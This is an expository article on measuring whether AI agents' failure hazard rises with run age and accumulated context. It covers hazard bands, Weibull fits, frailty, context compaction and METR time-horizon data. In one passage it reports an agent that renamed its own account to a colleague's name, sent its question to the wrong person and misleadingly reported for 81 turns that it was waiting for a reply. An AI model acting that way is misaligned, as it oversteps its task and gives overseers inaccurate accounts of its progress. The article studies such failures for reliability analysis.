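# Whether AI agent failure hazard rises with run age and accumulated context

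## Hazard, run age and accumulated context

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, in a loop until its task ends. A run is one continuous attempt, from the start to success, failure or cut-off, and its run age is the number of steps it has taken so far. Runs can last hundreds of steps. As a run that has not yet failed gets older, does it become more likely to fail at the next step, less likely, or neither? Engineers have long asked the same question about pumps and bearings, and they call a risk that rises with age wear-out.

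Whether the risk of failure rises during a run matters to anyone who tests agents on short tasks and then uses them for long ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, works through the simplest case, in which the risk stays constant. Doubling the length of the work then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. That forecast is too high if the risk rises with run age and too low if it falls.

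The error can be large. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had agents follow a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each node to reveal the next. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, reached the target in every trial at 2 and 4 hops and in 87% of trials at 8. Squaring 87% gives a predicted success rate of about 76% at 16 hops, but the actual rate was 13%. The results at 2 and 4 hops gave no sign of this drop. The experiment was small and used old models. The published rates look like fractions of 15 trials, and two of the weaker models did better at 16 hops than at 8, which is probably noise.

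### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from the instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request. Each new prompt therefore begins with the entire previous one. Codex's requests are also stateless, so at each step the model's only information about the run is what the harness sends.

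Models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Context fill is the number of tokens the agent receives at a step, or that number as a share of the limit that applies. The hard limit is the context window, which, as Bolin notes, covers the model's output as well as its input. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists windows of 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.05 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents can also write to and read from an external memory, meaning notes or databases outside the context. Its contents take up no context until the agent reads them.

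### Hazard, survival and censoring

The hazard at a step is the probability of failing at that step, given no failure so far. Survival is the probability of having got through every step up to some point. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, link the two with a product, in which λ₁ is the hazard at step 1, λ₂ the hazard at step 2, and so on:

S(N) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_N)

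With a hazard of 1% at every step, survival drops below one half at step 69.

Of 1,000 runs with a constant 1% hazard per step, about 10 fail at the first step. About 605 survive 50 steps, and about 6 of those fail at step 51. The number of failures per step falls because fewer runs remain, even though the hazard is unchanged. Three agents with this hazard over the first 50 steps would get the same score on a 50-step test, but their results could differ on longer runs. If the hazard from step 51 stays at 1% for one agent, doubles to 2% for another and halves to 0.5% for the third, then 37%, 22% and 47% of their runs, respectively, survive 100 steps.

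Many runs stop before they fail, so only their minimum lifetime is known. Statisticians call this censoring. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measured the step at which an agent first claimed a reward in 20-step episodes, and counted agents that had not claimed by the end as censored at step 20. Such runs should be counted as at risk up to the cut-off. Excluding them would remove the longest survivors and make the hazard look higher than it is. Successful runs are harder to handle, because a run that finishes its task at step 40 cannot fail at step 41. Treating it as censored assumes that it would have faced the same risk as the runs still going, which is doubtful if easy tasks finish first.

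The analyst also has to decide what counts as failure. Wang and colleagues distinguish a fault (the candidate cause), an error (a deviation in the agent's state or its surroundings) and a failure (a breach of what the task required). In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes. An analyst could date the failure to the renaming, the misdirected message or the end of the run, so the same log could produce a record of early or late failure.

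Mittal found that mean per-step accuracy in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. This drop does not show that the hazard rose, because the averages include steps taken after a first error and could fall even if the chance of making a first error never changed.

A hazard curve is also an average over whichever runs have survived. If some tasks are harder than others, the hard ones drop out early and the average falls, even when the risk within each task is constant or rising. Statisticians call such hidden differences frailty. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success rates over many tasks can leave the direction of the hazard within a task undetermined for this reason. (The direction is often expressed as the shape parameter of a Weibull model, a standard curve for lifetimes.)

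The shape of the hazard curve also depends on the unit used to measure age. If later steps each use more tokens than earlier ones, a hazard that is flat per token will rise per step, and measuring age in simulated days can give yet another shape. Ord uses the minutes a human would need for the task, which a harness doesn't log. A run is also sometimes old because it has already gone wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty.

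### How a run can age when the model does not

A language model's weights, the numbers set in training, normally stay the same throughout a run, so the model doesn't wear out as a mechanical part does. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) formalize this by holding the model, its instructions, its tool interface and its sampling procedure fixed, and treating the next action as a random draw that depends only on the context at that step. If such an agent receives exactly the same text at step 300 as at step 3, each possible action has the same probability at both steps. The result of the action also depends on the state of the world. Unless someone retrains or swaps the model partway through, run age can therefore affect failure hazard only through what the model receives and the world it has altered, which leaves four possible routes.

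One possible explanation is length alone, since a long context may be harder to use whatever it holds. Wang and colleagues cite research in which models failed to use relevant information in the middle of a long prompt. If length were all that mattered, an agent that began with 150,000 tokens of documents would be as likely to fail at its first step as an agent that had built up 150,000 tokens of history over a long run would be at its next step.

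Hazard could also rise because the accumulated history contains the agent's own mistakes, and later steps build on them. Experiments on this effect, called self-conditioning, suggest that a model errs more when its context contains its earlier errors. A simple probability model from Wang and colleagues shows how this could produce wear-out even if context length itself has no effect. A run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05 or recovers with probability r. None of these probabilities depends on age, but the hazard still rises, because a run that starts clean cannot fail at its first step and the contaminated share of surviving runs then grows. With no recovery (r = 0), the hazard approaches 3% per step as that share approaches three fifths. With r = 0.25, it levels off just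 below 0.5%. Survival to step 100 is about 0.1 without recovery and about 0.6 with it. The parameters are invented, but the mechanism is plausible, and it implies that a rising hazard can level off.

Long runs can also become more prone to failure because the agent loses information. When the history outgrows the context limit, the harness must drop or condense some of it. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses coins and later needs the result of a particular toss. If its summary is limited to a fixed length, the agent will eventually lose some of the results. Their remedy is to keep the full log outside the context for the agent to consult, which works only if the agent does consult it. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents for terminal work, describes a training campaign in which 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed because of a mismatched length setting.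 The agents continued with a short fragment of their history and repeated finished work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

The last route is through the agent's environment, outside the model. The agent's actions have lasting effects, so by step 300 it may face debts, stale stock or tangled code that it did not face at step 3. This can easily happen in simulated businesses such as Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending machine. Clearing the context does not fix these problems. Restoring the agent's own state would have left the renamed account under its false name. Wang and colleagues also report a benchmark, UndoBench, in which agents that simply retried after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. A long run has more chances to accumulate this sort of damage.

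None of these mechanisms necessarily raises the hazard. A longer history may contain the layout of a codebase that the agent spent its first 30 steps learning, and a well-kept project may be easier to work on at the end than at the start. Dropping old text can remove errors as well as facts. Whether the hazard rises or falls overall has to be measured, and the answer may well differ between tasks.

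### Three ways of handling the history

The harness determines how far run age and context fill can be told apart. Under full history, every action and tool result stays in the context. Under a sliding window, the agent sees only the latest N tokens of its history. Under periodic summarising, which developers usually call compaction, the context grows until it passes a budget, then the harness replaces it with a shorter version and it starts growing again. Min and colleagues stress that each new summary draws on the previous summary and the steps since, so an omission in one carries over into the next. The replacement need not be readable text. According to Bolin, Codex now receives a shorter list of items that includes an encrypted one.

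Suppose, for illustration, that the instructions take up 4,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. The sliding window keeps the latest 26,000 tokens of history. The summarising agent swaps its history for a 5,000-token summary whenever its context passes 30,000. The context then holds:

| Steps completed | Full history | Sliding window | Periodic summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
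| 27 | 31,000 | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| 100 | 104,000 | 30,000 | 16,000 |
| 200 | 204,000 | 30,000 | 28,000 |

When an agent keeps its full history, context length grows with run age, so either could cause a rising hazard. An agent on Claude Opus 4.5 would also have run out of context window shortly before step 200. With a sliding window, context length is constant after step 26, so it cannot explain any further rise in hazard. This still doesn't isolate run age, because the amount of forgotten history keeps growing and the external memory may grow too. With periodic summarising, the hazard should drop after each summary if context length drives it, and jump if lost information does.

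There is some evidence that errors jump just after an agent's context is summarized. Min and colleagues restored the same state of AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and office apps, and let the model MiniMax-M3 continue from either the raw recent history or the updated summary. At the first action, continuing from the summary led to 0.108 more blocked or erroneous actions on average than continuing from the raw history. A run may recover from a single error, so this figure does not directly measure a rise in the failure hazard.

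Real runs often end long before the context is full. Belcak and colleagues measured the largest context in each run of Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. With full history, the median was 32,000 tokens and the maximum 200,000. When the agent summarised at 18,000 tokens, the median was 19,000 and the maximum 22,000, and accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 70.0% with full history. That setting was the best of four, which biases its score upward, but accuracy was still 70.2% when the agent summarised after every action. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) reported worse results from compression on 40 computer-use tasks from OSWorld 2.0, where both a sliding window and a generic summary scored below the default agent, which had no added compression. Shortening the context reduces the risk of failure from long context but adds a risk of losing information, and which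 matters more seems to depend on how much of the old history the task still needs.

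## How to test for wear-out in agent runs

However the harness handles the history, the simplest test for wear-out needs only the step at which each run failed or stopped. The analyst splits run age into bands, counts the failures in each band, and divides by the steps at risk, meaning all the steps that runs took in that band before failing or stopping. In this invented example, 100 runs have a cut-off at step 200, and some stop earlier for unrelated reasons such as a server outage:

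| Steps | Runs entering | Failures | Steps at risk | Hazard per step | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 100 | 20 | 4,250 | 0.0047 | 0.24 |
| 51–100 | 70 | 18 | 2,750 | 0.0065 | 0.56 |
| 101–150 | 40 | 14 | 1,400 | 0.0100 | 1.06 |
| 151–200 | 16 | 8 | 600 | 0.0133 | 1.73 |

In the first band, 70 runs took all 50 steps and the 30 that failed or stopped averaged 25, for a total of 4,250 steps. The hazard nearly triples from the first band to the last, even though failures drop from 20 to 8. With so few failures, the size of the rise is uncertain, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the last band's hazard to the first band's is about 1.2 to 6.4.

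The last column approximates the Nelson-Aalen estimate, which is a running total of the hazard. The exact version needs no bands. At each step where a run fails, it adds the number of failures divided by the number of runs still at risk. Plotted against age, the total follows a straight line if the hazard is constant, bends upward under wear-out and flattens if the hazard falls. In the example there are 60 failures in 9,000 steps, so a constant hazard would give totals of 0.33, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.33. The actual totals start below that line and end above it. (They can exceed 1 because they are sums of hazards, not probabilities.)

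*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) applied age bands to a real model. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, processed a 400-step ledger and had to flag any record code that had appeared before. It made 7 first errors in 3,713 steps at risk before step 200 and 12 in 1,063 steps after it, so the hazard rose from 0.0019 to 0.011. Chance would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.00015), and a second machine gave much the same result. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the hazard appeared to double from 0.0082 to 0.018, but only 56 steps at risk remained after step 200, so the later figure is based on a single error.

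Even a well-measured rise in hazard may not be wear-out, because the work itself may change as the run goes on. In Serval's ledger, codes could repeat after gaps of 150 or 300 steps only late in the run, and those repeats were harder to catch. For gaps of 5 and 40 steps, which occurred throughout the run, the model's miss rate was no higher late than early.

### Fitting a Weibull curve

The Weibull model reduces the shape of the hazard to one number, k. The probability of surviving to age t is

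S(t) = exp{−(t/s)^k}

and the hazard at age t is

(k/s)(t/s)^(k−1)

where s is the age by which about 63% of runs have failed. Doubling the age multiplies the hazard by 2^(k−1), whatever the starting age. The multiplier is 0.76 at k = 0.6, exactly 1 at k = 1, and 1.41 at k = 1.5. The formula treats age as continuous, which makes little difference when the hazard per step is a few percent or less.

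At k = 1 the hazard is constant, and Ord proposes this case as a baseline. To test it, the analyst fits the model once with k free and once with k fixed at 1, then compares how probable the data are under each fit. If twice the difference in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84, the analyst rejects k = 1 at the 5% level. For the four bands in the table, the best fit is k ≈ 1.45, with a 95% interval of 1.12 to 1.87. The test statistic is about 7.1 (p ≈ 0.008), so the invented runs show wear-out.

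The precision of an estimate of k depends on the number of failures, not the number of runs. With n failures and no censoring, the standard error of ln k is about 0.78/√n. Five failures give a standard error of 0.35 and a 95% interval from half the estimate to twice the estimate, so a fitted k of 1.4 is compatible with both a falling and a steeply rising hazard. Narrowing the interval to about ±20% requires about 70 failures. For an 80% chance of rejecting k = 1, a study needs about 30 failures if the true k is 1.5, and about 145 if it is 1.2.

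Censoring increases the number of failures needed. If a common cut-off ends most runs before they fail, the standard error approaches 1/√n, where n is still the number of failures, and the ±20% interval requires about 115 failures. Studying a reliable agent therefore takes many runs. If 1% of runs fail, 500 runs yield about five failures.

A single k also can't describe a hazard that falls and then rises, because the formula only allows the hazard to move in one direction. This pattern is quite plausible for agents. Some runs might fail early because the agent misread the task, while the rest might go smoothly for a while and then fail more often as the history grows. Suppose the same steps at risk as in the table had produced 32, 8, 8 and 12 failures. The hazard would go from 0.0075 to 0.0029, then to 0.0057 and 0.0200. The fitted k is about 1.03, which looks like no ageing, yet the hazard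 rises sevenfold between the second band and the last. It is therefore worth plotting the cumulative hazard beside any Weibull fit.

Accurate prediction doesn't establish the shape of the hazard either. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) tested nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in conversations where up to eight follow-up prompts pressed them to abandon a correct answer. A Weibull model ranked the conversations by time of failure as well as a log-logistic model, whose hazard can rise and then fall. Both scored 0.874 on an index where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

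### Adding context fill and memory size

Banded hazards and Weibull fits can detect a rise but can't attribute it to run age, a fuller context or a larger memory. A discrete-time regression tries to separate them:

logit h(t) = α(t) + β·fill(t) + γ·memory(t)

Here h(t) is the hazard at step t, and logit h is the log-odds, ln(h/(1 − h)). The baseline α(t) describes how risk changes with age when context fill and external memory size stay the same, and β and γ are the effects of fill and memory size, respectively. Fill and memory size are time-varying covariates because each can change at every step.

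The data need one row for each step at which a run is at risk of failing. A run that fails at step 37 contributes 37 rows, with the outcome 0 in the first 36 and 1 in the last. A run cut off at step 200 contributes 200 rows of zeros. *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (2026), a statistics paper on medical records, uses this layout for patients followed over months or years. The baseline hazard can be a separate number for each step or a smooth curve. *Simultaneous Estimation and Model Choice for Big Discrete Time-to-Event Data* (2025) develops the smooth-curve option for large data sets.

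Suppose fill is measured in thousands of tokens and β is 0.01. Adding 50,000 tokens then multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.65, which raises a hazard from 1% to about 1.6%.

The regression can't estimate β if fill is a fixed function of age. For example, the full-history agent from the earlier table adds exactly 1,000 tokens at each step, so all its runs have the same fill at a given age. The analyst can then add any number c to β and subtract c·fill(t) from α(t) without changing the hazard at any step. If the log-odds of failure rise by 0.01 per step, the data fit equally well with β = 0.01 and a flat baseline, β = 0 and a baseline that rises by 0.01 per step, or β = 0.03 and a baseline that falls by 0.02 per step, no matter how many runs are collected. Forcing the baseline to be flat produces an estimate of β, but only by assuming that age has no effect of its own. The same problem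 affects γ if the agent saves one note of fixed length at every step.

Fill and age are less tightly linked in real logs, but their correlation still increases the number of failures a study needs. If one standard deviation of extra fill raises the hazard by half, a standard approximation shows that about 48 failures give an 80% chance of detecting the effect when fill is unrelated to age. That number rises to about 480 if age explains 90% of the variance in fill, and to about 4,800 if it explains 99%.

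The study therefore needs runs that differ in fill at the same age. Some of this variation comes from verbosity, since tool outputs vary in length and some models write longer messages than others. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran the open model Gemma4-31B inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. On ADE-Bench, a set of data-analytics tasks, Gemma averaged 18 turns and 37,200 tokens of context with reasoning on, and 109 turns and 60,300 tokens with it off, which is six times the turns but only 1.6 times the context. The two set-ups also differ in other ways that affect failure, so it is more useful to compare runs of one model on one task where a command happened to print 200 lines in one run and 20 in another.

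Periodic summarising also helps separate the effects of run age and context fill, because each summary reduces fill while run age keeps increasing. The regression should then include the number of summaries so far or the steps since the last one. Otherwise, the estimated effect of fill will mix the benefit of a shorter context with the harm of lost information.

Randomly assigning each run a context limit of, say, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens before it starts is better still. The analyst could then compare the two groups' failure hazards at each age. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) partly follows this design. It varies the context budget and the rule for managing the history while holding the planning method and tools fixed, and plots the percentage of runs still active at each turn. Runs stop being active when they finish or fail, so a hazard analysis would have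 to separate the two outcomes.

A random limit still doesn't isolate length, because a tighter limit also removes more of the history. Inserting irrelevant text at random steps adds length without removing anything, but the text may distract the model. Mittal gave models the same operations over the same number of turns, with either a full or a shortened history. For external memory, some runs could begin with a large store of old notes and others with an empty one. The notes the agent reads already count towards fill, so γ would mostly reflect the difficulty of finding the right note in a larger store.

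### When trouble fills the context

A positive β can also arise because failing runs fill their contexts faster. When an action fails, the harness appends the error message, stack trace or failed patch to the history. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that failed runs of Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning on averaged 79,200 tokens of context, compared with 44,400 for successful ones. In the most extreme case, 95.4% of the 2,757 attempts to edit files by Gemma without reasoning on ADE-Bench failed, and one run lasted 786 turns. Errors also make runs longer. In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), errors in the agent's environment made tasks take two to three times as many steps.

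This feedback can create a strong association between context length and failure even if length does no harm. Suppose a healthy run adds 1,000 tokens per step and has a hazard of 0.5% per step, while a run in trouble adds 2,000 tokens and has a hazard of 10%. Both start with 4,000 tokens of instructions. At step 50, a run that has been healthy throughout holds 54,000 tokens, and one that has been in trouble for the last ten steps holds 64,000. The fuller run is 20 times as likely to fail at the next step. Controlling for age doesn't remove this difference, because both runs are the same age, so it appears in the regression as an effect of fill.

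The bias can also go the other way. An idle agent may add very little text per step, like the one waiting for a reply in Wang and colleagues' example. Some agents tend to stop early on difficult tasks. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) gives this as the reason Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had a relatively high share of correct steps despite having the lowest success rate of the models tested. Yuan and colleagues found one case in which successful runs had larger contexts than failed ones. On the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro, Gemma without reasoning averaged 82,200 tokens when it succeeded and 72,300 when it failed, perhaps because some fixes require a lot of code in context.

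Total run length is even less reliable as a covariate, since nobody knows it until the run is over. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the link between length and failure reverses direction depending on whether the analysis controls for the agent or for task difficulty. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) classified 914 failures of the coding agent SWE-Agent. Coherence collapse made up 63.7% of failures in the longest quarter of runs and 21.7% in the shortest. Longer runs had more steps in which it could happen, so a constant hazard per step could also produce this kind of gap. Another failure type, in which the agent spoiled a nearly correct edit, stayed at 10–11% in every quarter.

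Several precautions reduce the feedback. The analyst should measure fill before each step and date the failure to the first error, not to the end of the run. As a check, the analyst can use the fill from 10 or 20 steps earlier, which should weaken any association caused by recent trouble. Controlling for the number of recent errors is riskier, because if a full context does harm by causing errors, this hides part of the effect being studied. Random limits avoid the problem if the analyst compares runs by their assigned limits and not by the fill they reached, because trouble during a run can't change a limit set at the start.

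### How frailty hides wear-out

Frailty, or differences in hazard between runs, distorts the estimated effect of age, while feedback distorts the estimate of β. Suppose half the runs have a constant hazard of 0.01 per step and half have a constant hazard of 0.10, perhaps because their tasks are harder. After 20 steps, 82% of the low-hazard runs survive but only 12% of the high-hazard runs, so high-hazard runs make up 13% of those left. The pooled hazard therefore falls from 0.055 at the first step to about 0.022 after 20 steps and 0.011 after 50, even though each run's hazard stays constant.

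The same process can hide real wear-out. Suppose every run's hazard doubles over those 20 steps, from 0.01 to 0.02 in the sturdy half and from 0.10 to 0.20 in the fragile half. About 75% of the sturdy runs and 5% of the fragile ones survive. The pooled hazard falls by almost half, to 0.030, even though the hazard of each surviving run has doubled.

A Weibull curve fitted to pooled runs will therefore tend to underestimate k. Zhao simulated success rates over many tasks with a constant hazard within each task, so the true k was 1, but the fitted cross-task shape κ was 0.532. Hamilton's Weibull fits to success rates across tasks may be biased in the same way.

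A rise in the pooled hazard is therefore stronger evidence about individual runs than a fall, which proves little. Pooling runs whose hazards are all flat or falling can't produce a rising hazard, so a genuine rise means the hazard is rising in at least some runs. This reasoning assumes that runs leave the pool only by failing or through cut-offs unrelated to their risk of failure, and task completion can violate that assumption. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a hazard of 0.005, and finish at step 50, while the other half are hard, with a hazard of 0.02, and continue. The pooled hazard jumps from about 0.010 at step 50 to 0.020 at step 51, even though no run is wearing out.

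*Normalised Local Hazard Plots* (2026) describes graphical checks of a constant-hazard model and shows that one of the plots tends to lie wholly above the time axis when the model omits a relevant covariate. The plot can reveal a problem with the model, but an analyst cannot distinguish a mixture of constant hazards from a hazard that truly falls by plotting lifetimes alone. That requires more information, such as the AI model used, the task and its difficulty, or repeated runs of the same task.

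A regression on context fill should compare runs of the same task wherever possible. If hard tasks come with longer files, the effect of task difficulty could look like an effect of context fill. Wang and colleagues cite pooled data on predicting agent failures that had a similar problem. Almost every comparison behind the headline accuracy score paired runs of different tasks, and within a single task the predictor did little better than chance early in a run.

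### Published regressions

A search of preprints found no agent study that runs a hazard regression on context fill or memory size measured at each step, though one may exist elsewhere. Some studies do part of this. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* fits a discrete-time logistic model to 84,540 runs, with a separate baseline for each step, but its other covariates, such as the agent's persona, stay fixed throughout a run.

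*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) fits a Cox model with time-varying covariates, using the turn as the unit of time. A Cox model is related to the logistic model but leaves the baseline hazard unspecified. Each covariate switches from 0 to 1 once a given type of contamination has occurred, such as a search result that reveals the answer. The event is reaching a correct answer, however, so a high hazard in this study is a sign of success.

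Li and colleagues come closest to testing for wear-out, modeling failure as the event with covariates that change at each turn. However, they study chatbots in conversations of at most eight turns, not agents with tools, and their length covariate counts the tokens in the current prompt, not the accumulated context. They also include cumulative drift, the total change in meaning between successive user prompts, which, like context fill, can only increase as the conversation goes on. Higher cumulative drift was associated with a lower hazard, which they interpret as a sign that models adapt.

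Frailty could produce the same pattern, since a conversation that has already survived several large shifts is probably a sturdy one. Li and colleagues argue that the effect is real because a second type of model gives the same result, with survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. But that model summarizes drift over each conversation. If the summaries stop at the failure, longer conversations accumulate more drift simply because they are longer. In another of their analyses, the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift failed after a median of 4.2 rounds, while low-risk conversations lasted 7.8 rounds or more. The protective effect is therefore doubtful, and an analysis of context fill could easily have the same problems.

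Detailed logs of context length exist. *TraceLab* (2026) recorded real coding sessions and measured how input length changed over 137,629 steps with Claude and 210,221 with Codex. The public version keeps token counts and timestamps but, to protect users, omits raw user messages and the text of tool inputs and outputs. Without that text, an outside analyst would struggle to tell when the first error in a session occurred.

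## Success rates across tasks of different lengths

The best-known argument about whether the hazard rises or falls during a run is based on how often agents succeed at short tasks compared with long ones. It doesn't use records of when each run went wrong. The data come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI agents can do.

### METR's tasks and the 50% time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks and timed skilled people on most of them. One task, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds, while another, making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts or, for 21 tasks that lacked usable timings, a researcher's estimate.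 Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

METR fits a separate curve for each agent:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time of the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the human time at which the agent's success rate is 50%. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's 2025 analysis of these data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

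### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Ord treated the success rate as a survival curve, with the time a human would need for the task in place of age. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each human-minute of work, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by h, the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that gives 19 minutes, and Ord considered the measured 15 minutes close enough given the noise. He suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, which would mean that agents rarely recover from mistakes. He had not run a formal statistical comparison and called the evidence suggestive.

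People did not fit this pattern. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20%. Ord thought that people might be better at repairing earlier errors, or that the human curve might combine results from people of different ability.

Hamilton (2026), in a blog post, fitted Weibull curves to the same kind of data. The fits span many tasks, so they estimate the cross-task shape κ, not the shape k of the hazard within a run. He found κ below 1 for every model and for humans, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. A February 2026 update added Claude Opus 4.5, which changed the results little.

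Hamilton concluded that "Models don't accumulate errors and get worse". He also reported no link between κ and model size, although his chart for this compares κ with accuracy. Better models had a lower hazard at every length, but their hazard did not fall faster. He warned that he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data, especially for older models that failed almost every task. He also cautioned that task length and difficulty are nearly inseparable in METR's data.

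The results changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. The Weibull curve's extra parameter guarantees that it fits at least as well as the constant-hazard curve, so Ord relied instead on κ being significantly below 1 for every model. He was puzzled by the result for Claude Opus 4.5. He had expected it to have an unusually low κ because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was ordinary, yet its κ was similar to that of other agents.

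### Curves that agree only in the middle

The Weibull curve fits no better than METR's log-logistic curve. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve fit better for seven models, and a joint analysis of all the models slightly favoured the log-logistic. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested how well several curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull did about as well as METR's standard curve, and a log-logistic with one slope for all models did best.

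The curves are hard to tell apart because they nearly coincide where most of the information lies. For an invented agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, they give:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 21 minutes | 23 seconds | 25% |

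The two flexible curves, the Weibull and the log-logistic, give similar 80% horizons, but their 99% horizons differ almost fourfold. The gap is wider in Hamilton's fits, and Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic's. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

### Task length is not run age

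A larger problem with Hamilton's conclusion is that these data don't show how the risk of failure changes during a run. The horizontal axis shows how long different tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as a measure of task difficulty, not of the time an agent spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A task that takes a person four hours may therefore require only a short run, and the number of steps in that run depends on the agent.

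The analysis also records each run only as a success or failure at the task's full length. A failed four-hour task is recorded the same way whether the agent went wrong at its first command or its last. A small drop in success between one-hour and four-hour tasks is a difference between two sets of tasks, and doesn't show how the risk of failure changes between the first and fourth hours of a run.

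To infer how hazard changes within a run from success rates across tasks of different lengths, an analyst needs what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that a task that takes a person t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer task. The analyst cannot test this with METR's data, which never include the same task at two lengths. The assumption looks doubtful for the shortest tasks, many of which are single questions. Choosing a file name from a list, for example, is not much like the opening seconds of an eight-hour programming project.

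A run can last a long time without involving a long task. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent that worked through all of them in one run would accumulate a lot of context, but each success would still count as success on a one-hour task.

### Why a shallow curve is compatible with wear-out

Even if the prefix assumption holds, frailty means that the curve cannot show a falling hazard within a task. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard λ per human-minute, and λ varies between tasks with an exponential distribution whose mean is 1/h. About one task in ten then has less than a tenth of the average hazard, and one in twenty has more than three times the average. The success rate over all tasks of length t is

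∫ h·e^(−hλ)·e^(−λt) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

with the integral running over all positive λ. This is exactly METR's curve with β = 1. With h at 60 minutes, it gives 50% success at one hour and 80% at 15 minutes, almost the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizons. An analyst who treats this as the survival curve of a single process will find that the hazard halves over the first hour, from 1/60 to 1/120 per minute, although no task has a falling hazard.

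The same thing can happen when every hazard rises. In the next invented example, hard, medium and easy tasks are equally common at every length, and all have k = 2, so the hazard doubles whenever the time worked doubles. The agent's 50% horizons are 10 minutes for hard tasks, one hour for medium tasks and six hours for easy tasks.

| Human time | Hard tasks | Medium tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
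|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 21% | 96% | 100% | 72% |
| 1 hour | 0% | 50% | 98% | 49% |
| 4 hours | 0% | 0% | 73% | 24% |

The overall success rate at four hours is 24%, whereas a constant hazard that matched the 49% at one hour would predict about 6%. A Weibull curve through the figures for 15 minutes and four hours has a κ of about 0.53, lower than Hamilton found for any leading model. The agent's hazard rises steeply in every task, but anyone who read κ as k would conclude that it falls steadily.

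Zhao proves more generally that any log-logistic curve with β at most 1 can arise from tasks that each have a constant hazard. Tasks that share a Weibull shape k and differ only in a multiplier on the hazard (frailty) can produce the observed curve if and only if k is at least β. For a Weibull curve, the condition is that k is at least κ. The proof allows any distribution of the multiplier, provided it is the same at every task length. The simulation in which Zhao obtained a fitted κ of 0.532 when the true k was 1 used one of the distributions from the proof.

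Mixing tasks can flatten the success curve but not steepen it. Under Zhao's assumptions, a κ of 0.6 therefore means that the hazard within a task cannot fall by more than about 24% with each doubling of time worked. There is no corresponding limit on how fast the hazard can rise. A κ of 0.6 does not support the limit Hamilton took from it.

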